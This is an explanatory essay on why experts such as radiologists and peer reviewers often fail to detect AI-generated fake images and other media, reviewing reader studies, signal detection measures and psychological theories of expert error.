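# Why subject-matter experts are fooled by AI-generated fakes

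## Subject expertise, detection skill and how tests score them

Radiologists learn to identify what a scan shows, such as a broken rib, fluid around a lung or a tumour. To detect an AI-generated scan, they must instead judge whether it came from a real patient.

An AI fake is an image, video, recording or piece of text that an AI system made or altered and that somebody presents as authentic. Researchers often call these synthetic media, and the press calls them deepfakes. Hospitals, scientific journals, schools, courts and companies mostly rely on people who know the field to notice them, on the natural assumption that a person who has seen ten thousand real X-rays ought to recognise an imitation. Some studies support this assumption and others do not, and comparing them requires a few definitions.

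### Two skills

Subject expertise is the ability to judge the content of a field, for example by reading X-rays, refereeing papers or marking essays. Detection skill is the ability to tell AI-made material from authentic material, whatever its subject.

Mickael Tordjman, a researcher at Mount Sinai in New York, and colleagues measured diagnostic skill and detection skill in the same people. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* describes 17 radiologists in six countries with 0 to 40 years of experience. They first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and diagnosed each one, as Blum (2026) reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*. Half of the images came from ChatGPT. The researchers revealed this only afterwards, then asked the radiologists to sort the images into real and AI-generated. The diagnoses were right about 92% of the time on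 real and fake images alike, according to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*. The radiologists sorted the images correctly about 75% of the time, with individual scores from just under 60% to 92%. Because a fake X-ray has no patient behind it, a "right" diagnosis can only mean one that fits the picture.

The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes the accuracy of a clinical interpretation in radiology from the authenticity of the evidence. Ordinary work mainly gives radiologists practice at interpretation. Clinicians often assume where an image came from without checking, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*.

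Judging image quality is a different task from detecting fakes, even when experts look closely. In *SurgRFO* (2026), a project that synthesises chest X-rays showing objects left behind in surgery, radiologists first scored images for quality without knowing that some were synthetic. Their scores for real and synthetic images did not differ significantly. When the researchers then asked which images were synthetic, both raters could tell moderately well, but they still labelled a substantial share of the synthetic images real.

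The two skills may still be related. Someone who knows how a spine normally curves may notice one that is too straight, one of the giveaways Tordjman lists. Many studies record years in practice, but this is only a rough measure of subject expertise. To learn whether the skills go together, researchers have to compare how well people with more and less expertise detect the same fakes.

Detection skill may be narrow. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) tested 172 young adults on both faces and voices. They classified 65% of the faces and 54% of the voices correctly, and a person's score on faces explained only about 2% of the variation in scores on voices. That link narrowly missed statistical significance, so a weak general ability remains possible, but a strong one looks unlikely, at least for these stimuli. *Generative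 AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which professional experience with forensics or facial recognition gave no reliable advantage by itself.

### How the fakes come about

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment from everything before it. Image generators come in several types. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to distinguish them from real ones. A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from pictures. It generates an image by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step until the result matches a written description. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT now also produce images on request. Text-to-speech systems read a script aloud in a generic voice,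 while voice cloning copies a particular person's voice from recordings. Ivory and colleagues cite research in which listeners detected generic voices more easily than clones.

None of these systems needs an event in the world to correspond to its output. How much of the output nevertheless comes from something real varies a good deal, and it matters for detection:

- *Generation from text alone.* The user describes a chest X-ray with a collapsed lung, and the system invents the whole image, ribs and all.
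- *Generation from a real source.* The user supplies a real X-ray of a healthy person along with the description. The system produces a new image that keeps much of the original anatomy and texture and adds the disease.
- *Editing of a real item.* Most of the item stays authentic and one part changes. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) lists the addition and removal of lesions in CT scans among the known forms of tampering.

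Wang and colleagues used image models from OpenAI and Google to make 1,280 fake chest radiographs, some from text alone and others starting from a real, healthy radiograph. They mixed these with 320 real ones, all showing one of four common conditions. Four board-certified radiologists caught 56.1% of the text-only fakes but only 34.0% of those that started from a real radiograph. Wang and colleagues liken the second method to "disease editing", which shows that my categories are not sharply separated.

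Editing also complicates the question of whether there was ever a patient. In an edited scan, the machine recorded a real patient's chest, and the only false part is the tumour, which the radiologist is there to examine.

A detection score applies to a particular generator at a particular date. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, call their result a "time-stamped snapshot" of generators available in July 2025. Wang and colleagues add that a product's name is little guarantee of which model is behind it, because companies keep updating the model.

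Newer generators do not always produce fakes that are harder to detect. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues showed 524 members of the public faces from five generators. Before any training, participants were right on 57% to 58% of single images when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a GAN from 2020. They were right on 88% to 89% when the fakes came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model from 2024, apparently because its faces look too polished. For text, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that judges' ability to tell human answers from AI answers differed markedly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

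Image resolution can also affect detection scores. In the 2021 study *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, radiologists trying to tell real chest X-rays from GAN-generated ones did no better than guessing at 128 by 128 pixels but reached 71% accuracy at 512 by 512.

### Reader studies and the chance level

Most of the evidence comes from reader studies, in which people judge a mix of real and AI-made items. Reader studies that use images are also called visual Turing tests. Participants in a warned test know that some items may be fake, while in an unwarned test they do not, and researchers watch whether anyone raises a doubt. Many studies also collect a confidence rating for each answer, so researchers can check calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy.

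If half of the items are fake, a person who guesses at random will score 50% on average, which is the chance level. An individual can score well above that by luck. In the study by Guo and colleagues, each participant judged ten single images before training, and about one in six people guessing at random would get seven or more right. Averages over many readers and many items are more reliable than one person's score.

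Plain accuracy is misleading when the test set is unbalanced. Fakes made up 80% of the images that Wang and colleagues showed, so a reader who called everything fake would have scored 80%. Their radiologists scored only about 55%, yet they distinguished fakes from authentic images better than chance. Sensitivity, the share of fakes that readers call fake, and specificity, the share of authentic items that readers call authentic, together give a better picture. Wang and colleagues report a sensitivity of 45.0% and a specificity of 92.4%. The average of the two, 68.7%, is the balanced accuracy, which has a chance level of 50% whatever the mix of fake and authentic items.

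Some researchers define sensitivity and specificity the other way round. In *Towards Generalizable Tumor Synthesis* (2024), four radiologists judged real and synthetic tumours in CT scans, and "positive" meant real. The paper's sensitivity of more than 90% is therefore the rate at which the radiologists accepted real tumours, which is specificity as defined above. Their sensitivity to fakes was between 22.5% and 55%, depending on the reader and the organ.

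### Separating ability from leaning

A reader can raise sensitivity without any skill by calling more things fake, but specificity then falls. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a reader's skill from their tendency to call things fake.

It assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of fakeness. Fakes give a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like two bell curves whose peaks stand some distance apart. The reader picks a cut-off and calls everything above it fake. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, says where the cut-off sits relative to the midpoint between them. Kamali and colleagues give the usual formulas:

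d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is the share of authentic items that the reader calls fake, which equals one minus the specificity. Z turns a proportion into a standard normal score, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell fakes from authentic items. A negative c means that the reader leans towards answering "fake", and a positive c means that the reader leans towards "real".

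Take two invented readers who judge 100 fakes and 100 authentic items.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake | 84% | 50% |
| Authentic items called fake | 50% | 16% |
| Correct overall | 67% | 67% |
| d′ | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| c | about −0.5 | about +0.5 |

The sum is 1 − 0 = 1 for A and 0 − (−1) = 1 for B. They have the same accuracy and ability to discriminate, but A lets 16 fakes through and rejects 50 genuine items, while B lets 50 fakes through and rejects 16 genuine items. Which of them a hospital should prefer depends on how serious each type of error is and how common fakes are among the scans it receives.

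Real judges differ in this way too. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on the same face portraits that 1,667 adults had judged earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, and people in their twenties averaged 88.5%. The model's d′ was far higher, at 3.41 against about 2.4, but its c was −0.97, while theirs was close to zero. It flagged all 132 fakes but also 22.7% of the real photographs, and these false alarms brought its balanced accuracy down to about the young adults' level.

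In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists correctly identified 74% of synthetic chest X-rays and 86% of real ones. A year later, Wang and colleagues found a detection rate of only 45%. The same formulas, applied to the published percentages, give a d′ of about 1.7 for the earlier study and 1.3 for the later one, with c rising from about +0.2 to +0.8. Discrimination was lower in the later study, but its readers were also much more reluctant to call an image fake, which accounts for part of the drop in detection. The comparison is rough because the images, readers and instructions all differed, and pooling several readers into one percentage makes d′ slightly less accurate.

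The formulas for d′ and c fail when a reader's hit or false-alarm rate is 0% or 100%, because z has no finite value there. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) sets out a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of items. One radiologist in the tumour study accepted all 120 real liver tumours and caught 39.2% of the synthetic ones. With the correction, that reader's d′ is about 2.4 and c about +1.5, which means good discrimination with a very strong leaning to "real". The sign of c flips if researchers count authentic items as the signal, but d′ stays the same. Ivory and colleagues count them this way, so their c of −0.24 for faces is +0.24 in the convention used here, which means their participants leaned towards "real".

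In some studies, readers see a fake and a real item side by side and must say which is which. Scores are higher in this format, partly for a mathematical reason. An unbiased reader with a d′ of 1.0 should get about 69% of single items right and about 76% of pairs. Having a real item for comparison can also make small faults visible. Wang and colleagues showed each reader the fakes made from real radiographs that the reader had previously failed to detect, each beside a real radiograph of the same disease. This time, the readers picked out 79% of the fakes from OpenAI's model and 84% of those from Google's. Radiologists at work seldom have a matching real image for comparison, so scores on single images better reflect practice.

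## Why knowing a subject may not help in spotting fakes of it

Psychologists' research on expert error, which began long before AI fakes existed, suggests several reasons why radiologists might be no better than anyone else at spotting a fake X-ray, and one strong reason to expect them to be better. Most of the experiments used fingerprints, lies or faces, so they do not settle whether expertise helps specialists spot fakes in their own field. But they lead to predictions that reader studies can test.

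### Skill depends on feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman was known for showing how intuitive judgment fails, while Klein studied fire commanders and nurses whose intuition often works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

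An intuition counts as skilled only if the environment contains reliable cues and the person has had enough practice to learn them, with quick and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care appear to meet both conditions, and some can recognise a dangerous infection before the blood test turns positive. Stock pickers do not meet the first, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, so he was spreading the disease himself.

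For AI fakes, the first condition probably holds at any given moment, because generators leave regular traces, although these change when a company updates its model. The second condition seems to be met much less well. A biopsy, an operation or a later scan can show a radiologist whether a diagnosis was right, but nothing comparable shows whether the image came from a patient. If a fake gets past a radiologist, a journal referee or a teacher, usually nobody finds out, and the reviewer remembers it as genuine. Reviewers get feedback on the fakes they catch, so they mostly learn about the kinds they could already recognise.

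This is an inference from how the jobs work, and it fits some jobs better than others. A company that pays a forged invoice will probably hear about it from the real supplier. In radiology, a fake may even give false reassurance, because the reader can reach a diagnosis that makes sense. The diagnoses made by radiologists in Tordjman's study fitted the fake X-rays as well as the real ones.

Kahneman and Klein also doubt that skill in one task carries over to the next. They think expertise is normally "fractionated". Auditors, for example, may be good at judging hard figures such as accounts receivable but much worse at judging signs of fraud. The example comes from the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well and others in which they perform poorly. Auditors, physicians and nurses appear on both lists. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in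 Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under specifiable conditions.

Shanteau also listed livestock judges, grain inspectors and photo interpreters among the experts who tend to perform well, and he thought skill develops more easily when the thing being judged does not change. An X-ray does not change either, so his account is consistent with radiologists becoming good at detecting fakes, provided somebody tells them which images were fake.

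### Attention follows the task

A reviewer may know enough to spot a fake and still miss it while looking for something else. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on another task. *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (Drew, Võ and Wolfe, 2013) reports a test in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that can be early cancers. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not see it. Eye tracking showed that most of those who missed it had looked directly at it.

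Drew, Võ and Wolfe also gave the task to people without medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla, so the experiment does not show that expertise makes people miss things.

In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) give better evidence that expertise can have a drawback. They asked 40 Australian fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to compare six pairs of fingerprints, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. For half of each group, the gorilla was one centimetre tall and near the edge of a print. For the other half, it covered nearly the whole print and looked like ridges thickened by extra pressure.

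| | Analysts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The difference for the small gorilla could easily be due to chance. The analysts did worse on the large one, even though they spent about twice as long on that last pair (108 seconds against 55) and were better at matching prints across the test (93% correct against 69%). Robson and Tangen suggest that analysts learn to ignore variations in pressure, since the same finger can leave a light print or a heavy one.

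Experts may miss AI fakes because they have learned to ignore details that don't matter in their usual work. Radiologists learn to disregard differences in noise, contrast and positioning between scanners, but an AI generator may leave traces in those same features. Similarly, a teacher who marks for argument may overlook an oddly even prose style.

The evidence is thin, though. Each cell of the table has only 20 people, and the gap for the large gorilla was no longer significant when Robson and Tangen counted only those who mentioned it during the comparison, before any follow-up question. They also cite contrary findings, including an experiment in which skilled basketball players were more likely than novices to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers on the phenomenon in radiology. Some used unexpected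 findings that would matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass, which are closer to practice than a gorilla. Even a missed mass is an imperfect model of a missed fake, because the mass has a location in the image, whereas a wholly generated image may have no particular spot that a reader failed to notice.

### AI fakes can look more typical than real things

Kahneman and Klein say that experts notice anomalies through their sense of what is typical and familiar. A generator could escape experts' notice by producing items more typical than most real ones.

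The evidence comes from faces, which nearly everyone has a lifetime of practice in looking at. In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) showed 124 white American adults 100 white faces each, half of them photographs and half made by StyleGAN2. Participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces to be human but only 51.1% of the real ones, an effect the researchers call hyperrealism. The participants' d′ was −0.49, which means they could tell the two kinds apart to some degree but had the labels the wrong way round.

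The researchers explain this with face-space theory, which holds that the mind represents each face as a point in a many-dimensional space, based on how it differs from an average face at the centre. Most real faces cluster near the centre, while distinctive faces lie further out. Faces near the centre seem familiar but are hard to remember because they have many close neighbours. A generator learns the most common patterns in its training pictures best, so its faces should fall closer to the centre than real faces do.

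To test this, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people, who did not know that any of the faces were artificial, to rate the same faces. Each person rated one of 14 attributes. The raters judged the AI faces to be more average, more familiar, more attractive and less memorable than the real ones, as the theory implies. The researchers then compared these ratings with the judgments in the first experiment. People had taken familiar, well-proportioned and forgettable faces to be human, which misled them. They were right to be suspicious of very attractive and symmetrical faces. They did not use averageness itself, although it was a valid cue.

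A standard machine-learning classifier, using only the human ratings, sorted the faces into real and fake with 94% accuracy. This also bears on the feedback theory, because it shows that reliable cues existed and that ordinary people could perceive them. The participants had never had a chance to learn which cues indicated a real face and which a fake one.

The effect also seems to depend on the generator's training data. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, in which participants judged white AI faces to be human 69.5% of the time, compared with 52.2% for real white faces. For all other faces, both rates were about 51%. The AI faces came from StyleGAN2, and roughly 69% of the faces in its training set were white.

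Later results have weakened this explanation. Ivory and colleagues used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, and found no hyperrealism. Participants judged about 74% of the real faces to be real, compared with 43% of the AI faces, and rated the AI faces as slightly more distinctive. The study also used faces from several ethnic groups, so the generator was not the only difference from earlier work.

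Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured averageness directly. They located 478 landmarks on each of 1,200 faces, a third of them real, a third from StyleGAN2 and a third from Firefly, and calculated how far each face lay from the average real face of the same sex and ethnic group. AI faces from both generators were slightly more average than real ones. Within each group, however, people identified the most average AI faces about as often as the least average, so face shape does not seem to be what fools them. The averageness that Miller's participants reported may depend on something else, and Ivory and Nightingale suggest that measured and perceived averageness may be separate.

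Hyperrealism still appears in recent research. The University of Florida's *Deepfake faces appear “hyperreal.” These brain scans may explain why* (2026) describes an experiment in which 126 adults aged 18 to 89 rated 40 AI faces as more real than 40 photographs while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The anterior insula, a region that helps pick out information that may call for caution, was less active when they looked at the AI faces. The lower activity could have caused the mistake or resulted from finding the faces convincing. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found no equivalent effect for voices.

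All this might carry over to X-rays or essays, but we shouldn't assume that it does. A generator trained on thousands of chest X-rays will tend to draw pneumonia the way it looks in most of them. A radiologist would recognise it at once and feel reassured that the image is real, while someone who doesn't know what pneumonia looks like could not be reassured in that way. Expertise could then make fakes harder to spot, as in the attention theory. But radiologists also know from experience that real patients' bodies are irregular, and the overly straight spines on Tordjman's list show that excessive neatness can be a clue that an image is fake.

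### People presume that material is genuine

Ivory and colleagues interpret their results partly through truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain deception. According to the theory, people assume a message is honest until something makes them suspicious. This habit is sensible where most messages are honest, and nearly everything that passes through a hospital's scanners or a court's files is authentic.

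Research on lie detection provides the largest body of evidence about professionals in a comparable position. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) pooled experiments with more than 24,000 judges. On average, people classified 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If lies are treated as fakes, discrimination (d′) is about 0.2 and leaning (c) is about +0.2, so the judges had very little ability to tell lies from truths and leaned moderately towards "honest". Listeners in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues had the same d′, 0.20, for cloned voices.

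Michael Aamodt and Heather Custer's *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (2006) found that people whose work involves catching liars, such as police officers and judges, were hardly better at it than students. The professionals were right about 55.5% of the time and the students about 54%. Job experience was not significantly related to accuracy.

A common objection is that the liars in these experiments had little to lose, and that police officers might do better with a frightened suspect. The comparison with AI fakes is also limited because a lie need not leave any sign in the speaker's behaviour, whereas a generated image may contain artefacts that a trained person or a program can find. The finding about leaning towards one answer probably applies to AI fakes better than the finding about ability. Participants in the experiment by Ivory and colleagues leaned towards "real" for both faces and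 voices even though they knew that some were synthetic. The researchers think the lean is probably stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has raised the possibility of fakes.

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, announced the discovery of an unknown Vermeer, *The Supper at Emmaus*, and ranked it among the painter's greatest works. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch artist, had recently painted it on a seventeenth-century canvas, using a synthetic resin to make the paint as hard as old paint. He chose a religious subject to appeal to scholars, some of whom, including Bredius, suspected that Vermeer had painted more religious scenes than the few that survived. Bredius's knowledge of Vermeer gave him a reason to want the picture to be real that a casual visitor would not have had.

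Agents of the art dealer Joseph Duveen saw the painting in the same year and cabled their New York office that it was a fake, but a Rotterdam museum acquired it anyway. The forgery came to light in 1945, after the Dutch authorities had arrested Van Meegeren over another of his "Vermeers", which had ended up with Hermann Göring. Bredius therefore got feedback on his judgment eight years after he made it, and only because Van Meegeren confessed to forgery to escape a charge of collaboration.

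The second fraud was a deliberate test. Around 1980, the physicist Peter Phillips ran a laboratory for psychical research at Washington University in St Louis, which was studying people who seemed able to bend metal with their minds. In a scheme he called Project Alpha, the magician James Randi arranged for two young conjurors, Steve Shaw and Michael Edwards, to volunteer as psychics. They used simple tricks such as swapping the labels on spoons, and for a long time the researchers took some of their feats seriously. Randi had written to Phillips advising him how to prevent cheating. By his account, the two conjurors had also agreed to confess if anyone asked whether they were faking, and nobody did. Their apparent powers faded when the laboratory tightened its controls.

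Phillips's training in physics had prepared him to study phenomena that involve no deliberate deception. Magicians had the skill he needed. Both stories are famous because somebody confessed, and they don't show how often specialists are fooled.

### Why subject knowledge could help

Specialists can see the same flaws as lay people, such as waxy skin, garbled lettering and smeared edges, and can also judge whether the content makes sense. Unless something interferes, they should do at least as well as lay people, and better on any fake with a mistake in its content.

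A generator can make each part of an item plausible and still combine the parts in a way that cannot occur, and specialists know a great deal about which combinations do occur. For example, air trapped under pressure around one lung pushes the heart and windpipe towards the opposite side of the chest. An X-ray that showed them shifted towards the trapped air would puzzle a radiologist but look ordinary to most people. A fake legal judgment may cite a court that had no power to hear the case, and a fake chemistry paper may report more product than the starting materials could yield.

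Experts also do not need to know in advance what the mistake will be. Klein regards the ability to recognise anomalous situations as a mark of authentic expertise, and he and Kahneman mention physicians who sense that a case fits no familiar category and then start a deliberate search. The neonatal nurses could not at first explain how they recognised infection. When researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses identified signs that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, including a few that were the opposite of the signs in adults. A lay person, or even a doctor who treats only adults, would have misread those few. A radiologist might likewise feel that a fake scan is wrong before being able to say why.

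Practice also makes the main task easier, which may leave more attention for surprises. The gorilla experiment fits this view, though it is better known for the radiologists who missed the gorilla. Four of the 24 radiologists saw it, and none of the untrained observers did.

Evidence from faces also counts against the typicality theory. Dunn and colleagues (2026) report in *Too good to be true* that super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, were more likely to judge a face to be AI-made the closer it was to the centre of face-space. Ordinary participants showed no such pattern. Super-recognisers seem to have learned from their greater familiarity with real faces that some faces are too average, without any training on fakes.

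The argument that expertise helps depends on the fake containing a mistake and the specialist looking for one. A real scan with an added tumour offers few anatomical clues. Wang's radiologists did better on X-rays generated from text alone than on those that started from a real image. That would be expected if they were relying on anatomy, but the text-only images may also have differed in texture. As generators improve, they will make fewer content mistakes, and the specialist's extra advantage should shrink.

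### Telling the theories apart

Three comparisons do most of the work in separating these ideas.

| Theory | Specialists and lay people on the same fakes | Effect of a warning | Effect of practice on labelled fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needs feedback | Little difference, unless the specialists have had feedback on fakes | Small, since a warning does not teach anyone the cues | Large, at least for the same generator |
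| Attention follows the task | Specialists may do worse if the traces lie in details they have learned to ignore | Large | Small once people know what to look for |
| Fakes look typical | Specialists may do worse on textbook-like fakes and may reject unusual real items | Small, and possibly in the wrong direction | Large if people learn to distrust neatness |
| People presume honesty | Both groups lean towards "real" | More fakes caught, with more false alarms | More suspicion, with little gain in d′ |
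| Specialists have extra clues | Specialists do better, mostly on fakes with errors of content | Larger for specialists | Larger for lay people, who have more to learn |

These are tendencies, and several of the theories could be true at once. A radiologist might know anatomical clues that would help expose a fake but never use them, because the task is to find a tumour and the image is presumed real. In that case, specialists would outperform lay people when warned about fakes and lose much of that lead when not warned. If specialists did no better than lay people even after a warning, and on fakes with obvious anatomical errors, that would be strong evidence against the extra-clues theory.

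## Tests in which specialists know that some items are fake

Most tests that warn specialists some items are fake come from medicine, and many are by-products of other work. A team builds an image generator, often to supply training data for diagnostic software, and asks a few clinicians to distinguish its images from real ones, hoping they will fail.

Specialists who have been warned about fakes should be less distracted and less likely to presume honesty, so these tests give them a good chance to show their expertise.

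### Chest radiographs

Wang and colleagues collected 6,400 judgments from four radiologists with 4 to 20 years of experience. Each of the 320 real radiographs came from a patient with an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia. The researchers turned each patient's age, sex and reported findings into a prompt. For each prompt, the OpenAI and Google models each made one fake from the prompt alone and another from the prompt plus a healthy radiograph of someone of the same sex and similar age. The radiologists saw the 1,600 images one at a time, in random order, without knowing how many were fake.

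The radiologists' sensitivity of 45.0% and specificity of 92.4% give a d′ of about 1.3 and a c of about +0.8, which means they had some skill but were strongly biased towards answering "real". Readers with the same d′ and no bias would have caught about 74% of the fakes, but would also have called about 26% of the real radiographs fake. These radiologists answered "fake" only 38% of the time in a set that was 80% fake, and 96% of those answers were right.

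The readers may have expected fewer fakes. The researchers also gave them each patient's age, sex and disease, along with the most relevant finding from the report. The models had worked from the same findings, so a fake would often match its description, which may have reassured the readers.

Detection depended on how the fake was made. The last column of the table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the statistical features of two sets of images differ. For comparison, the FID between two random halves of the real set was about 43.

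| Source of the fakes | Fakes caught | FID from the real radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Google model, text alone | 63.5% | 144 |
| OpenAI model, text alone | 48.7% | 118 |
| Google model, starting from a real radiograph | 37.8% | 105 |
| OpenAI model, starting from a real radiograph | 30.2% | 53 |

The radiologists caught fewer fakes in the groups that were closer to the real radiographs. Across both models, d′ was about 1.6 for fakes generated from text alone and about 1.0 for fakes that started from a real radiograph, so the second kind were harder to recognise even for readers willing to say "fake".

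The radiologists also caught more of the fakes that showed a collapsed lung (55.2%) than of those that showed pneumonia (39.1%). The edge of a collapsed lung appears on a radiograph as a fine line, and the researchers suspect that the models drew it badly. If so, subject expertise helped, because a reader has to know what the line should look like. But the researchers did not ask the radiologists how they recognized the fakes, so this explanation is a guess.

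The four radiologists also differed greatly. Of the 640 fakes based on a real radiograph, they caught 324, 278, 193 and 75, according to the published counts of missed images. The reader who caught 75 was the one with 4 years of experience, but a single person can't show much about the effect of experience. Without each reader's false-alarm rate, it is also impossible to tell whether that radiologist was worse at spotting fakes or just more reluctant to call an image fake.

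In the side-by-side follow-up, the readers picked out 82% of the fakes that they had missed. The most experienced, who had missed 362 fakes, identified 98% of them, and the least experienced identified 69%. If the pairs had only removed the readers' tendency to answer "real", the bell-curve model would predict a success rate of about two in three, so having a real image for comparison probably also helped. The readers also had an advantage because they had seen all of the images before and because the same real radiograph could appear in two pairs, beside a different fake each time. Even so, most of the missed fakes must have contained traces that a radiologist could see.

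### Altered research images

Peer reviewers face a similar problem when someone alters a figure in a paper. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on western blots and xenograft images. A western blot shows proteins as dark bands, and a darker band usually means more of the protein. Xenograft images are photographs of tumours grown in laboratory animals, often laid out to compare treated and untreated tumours.

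The researchers took 52 authentic images from 16 published studies and used ChatGPT Images 2.0, an image model that OpenAI released in 2026, to forge a version of each. They asked it in ordinary language to keep the look of the image but reverse the result, so that a protein that had gone down would appear to go up. They then mixed the 52 forgeries with the 52 originals. The readers were 24 researchers with PhD-level training and more than five years of experience in urology, oncology or molecular biology. All were active peer reviewers who knew these types of image well, and none were trained to spot forgeries beforehand.

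The reviewers' average accuracy was 50.5%. They called 38.5% of the forgeries fake, but they also called 38.5% of the authentic images fake, so their d′ was zero. Their c was about +0.3, a moderate leaning towards "real". The share of forgeries caught varied a good deal between reviewers (standard deviation 18.9 percentage points), but overall accuracy varied much less (6.9 points). Reviewers who caught more forgeries must therefore mostly have rejected more authentic images as well, which means they differed in how suspicious they were and hardly at all in skill.

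Reviewers did worse on western blots than the radiologists did on chest radiographs, perhaps partly because of what the images show. The ribs, blood vessels and heart in a chest radiograph have to fit together, whereas a western blot is a row of grey smudges, and a real one could have light and dark in either order. If specialists' main advantage is recognising impossible combinations, it would help them little with a forged blot.

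Luo and colleagues made 5 to 10 attempts on average and discarded the failures, so the reviewers saw only the best forgeries. That is reasonable for testing whether a determined cheat could get a false result past reviewers, because a cheat would also discard the bad versions. But it means the 50.5% figure does not estimate how well reviewers would do on AI-altered figures in general. The researchers add that they tested a small set of images of two types, and that the results should not be extended to biomedical images as a whole.

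Software did better than the reviewers on the same images, but not well. Luo and colleagues ran three commercial detectors and scored each by its area under the curve, which is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen forgery a higher fakeness score than a randomly chosen authentic image. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. AI or Not reached 0.790, Is It AI 0.733 and Illuminarty 0.485. In the bell-curve model, 0.790 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.1, clearly better than the reviewers' result. All three tools were designed mainly for general images, not blots, and the researchers found no cut-off score that a journal could safely rely on. They recommend that journals ask for raw images and check file data rather than rely on detectors.

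An earlier survey of materials scientists also found that experts did badly, though its result is harder to interpret. Nadiia Davydiuk, Quinn Besford and colleagues showed 250 scientists microscope images of nanomaterials, some real and some made with ChatGPT. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *Raw Data as the Verification Layer*, gives the experts' accuracy as 40% to 51% and calls this indistinguishable from chance. But participants could also answer "unsure", according to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter (2025), a research cluster at the University of Hamburg. If the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, chance was below 50% and some participants may have had a little skill. For example, someone who answered "unsure" a fifth of the time and guessed the rest would score 40% on average. The Hamburg account also says each participant saw either the real or the AI-made version of an image,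 whereas Chemistry World describes real and fake images shown in pairs.

### How results vary with the generator

Earlier medical tests produced scores from near chance to about 80%, and much of the variation seems to come from differences between the fakes. In 2022, most generators were low-resolution GANs. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism* (2022), Higaki, Kawada and colleagues asked nine cardiologists to judge ten images each of blood flow in the heart muscle. They got 61.1% right, which was not significantly better than guessing with so few images. None of them had heard of GANs. Six months later, the researchers told them that the fakes were slightly blurred in colour, and they scored 80.0%.

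In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography*, Myong, Yoon and colleagues (2023) gave five radiologists 103 chest radiographs, 55 of them generated by a GAN. Accuracy was 66.2%, with individual scores from 57% to 78%. The radiologists could tell real from fake to a fair degree, since they called 58% of the fakes artificial but only 24% of the real radiographs. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the radiologists were no better than random guessing at identifying the fakes, because their sensitivity was close to 50%. (The paper gives it as 53.5% in one place and 57.8% in another, and the individual readers' scores support the second figure.) Sensitivity alone can't show that they were guessing, because it doesn't measure how often they called real radiographs artificial.

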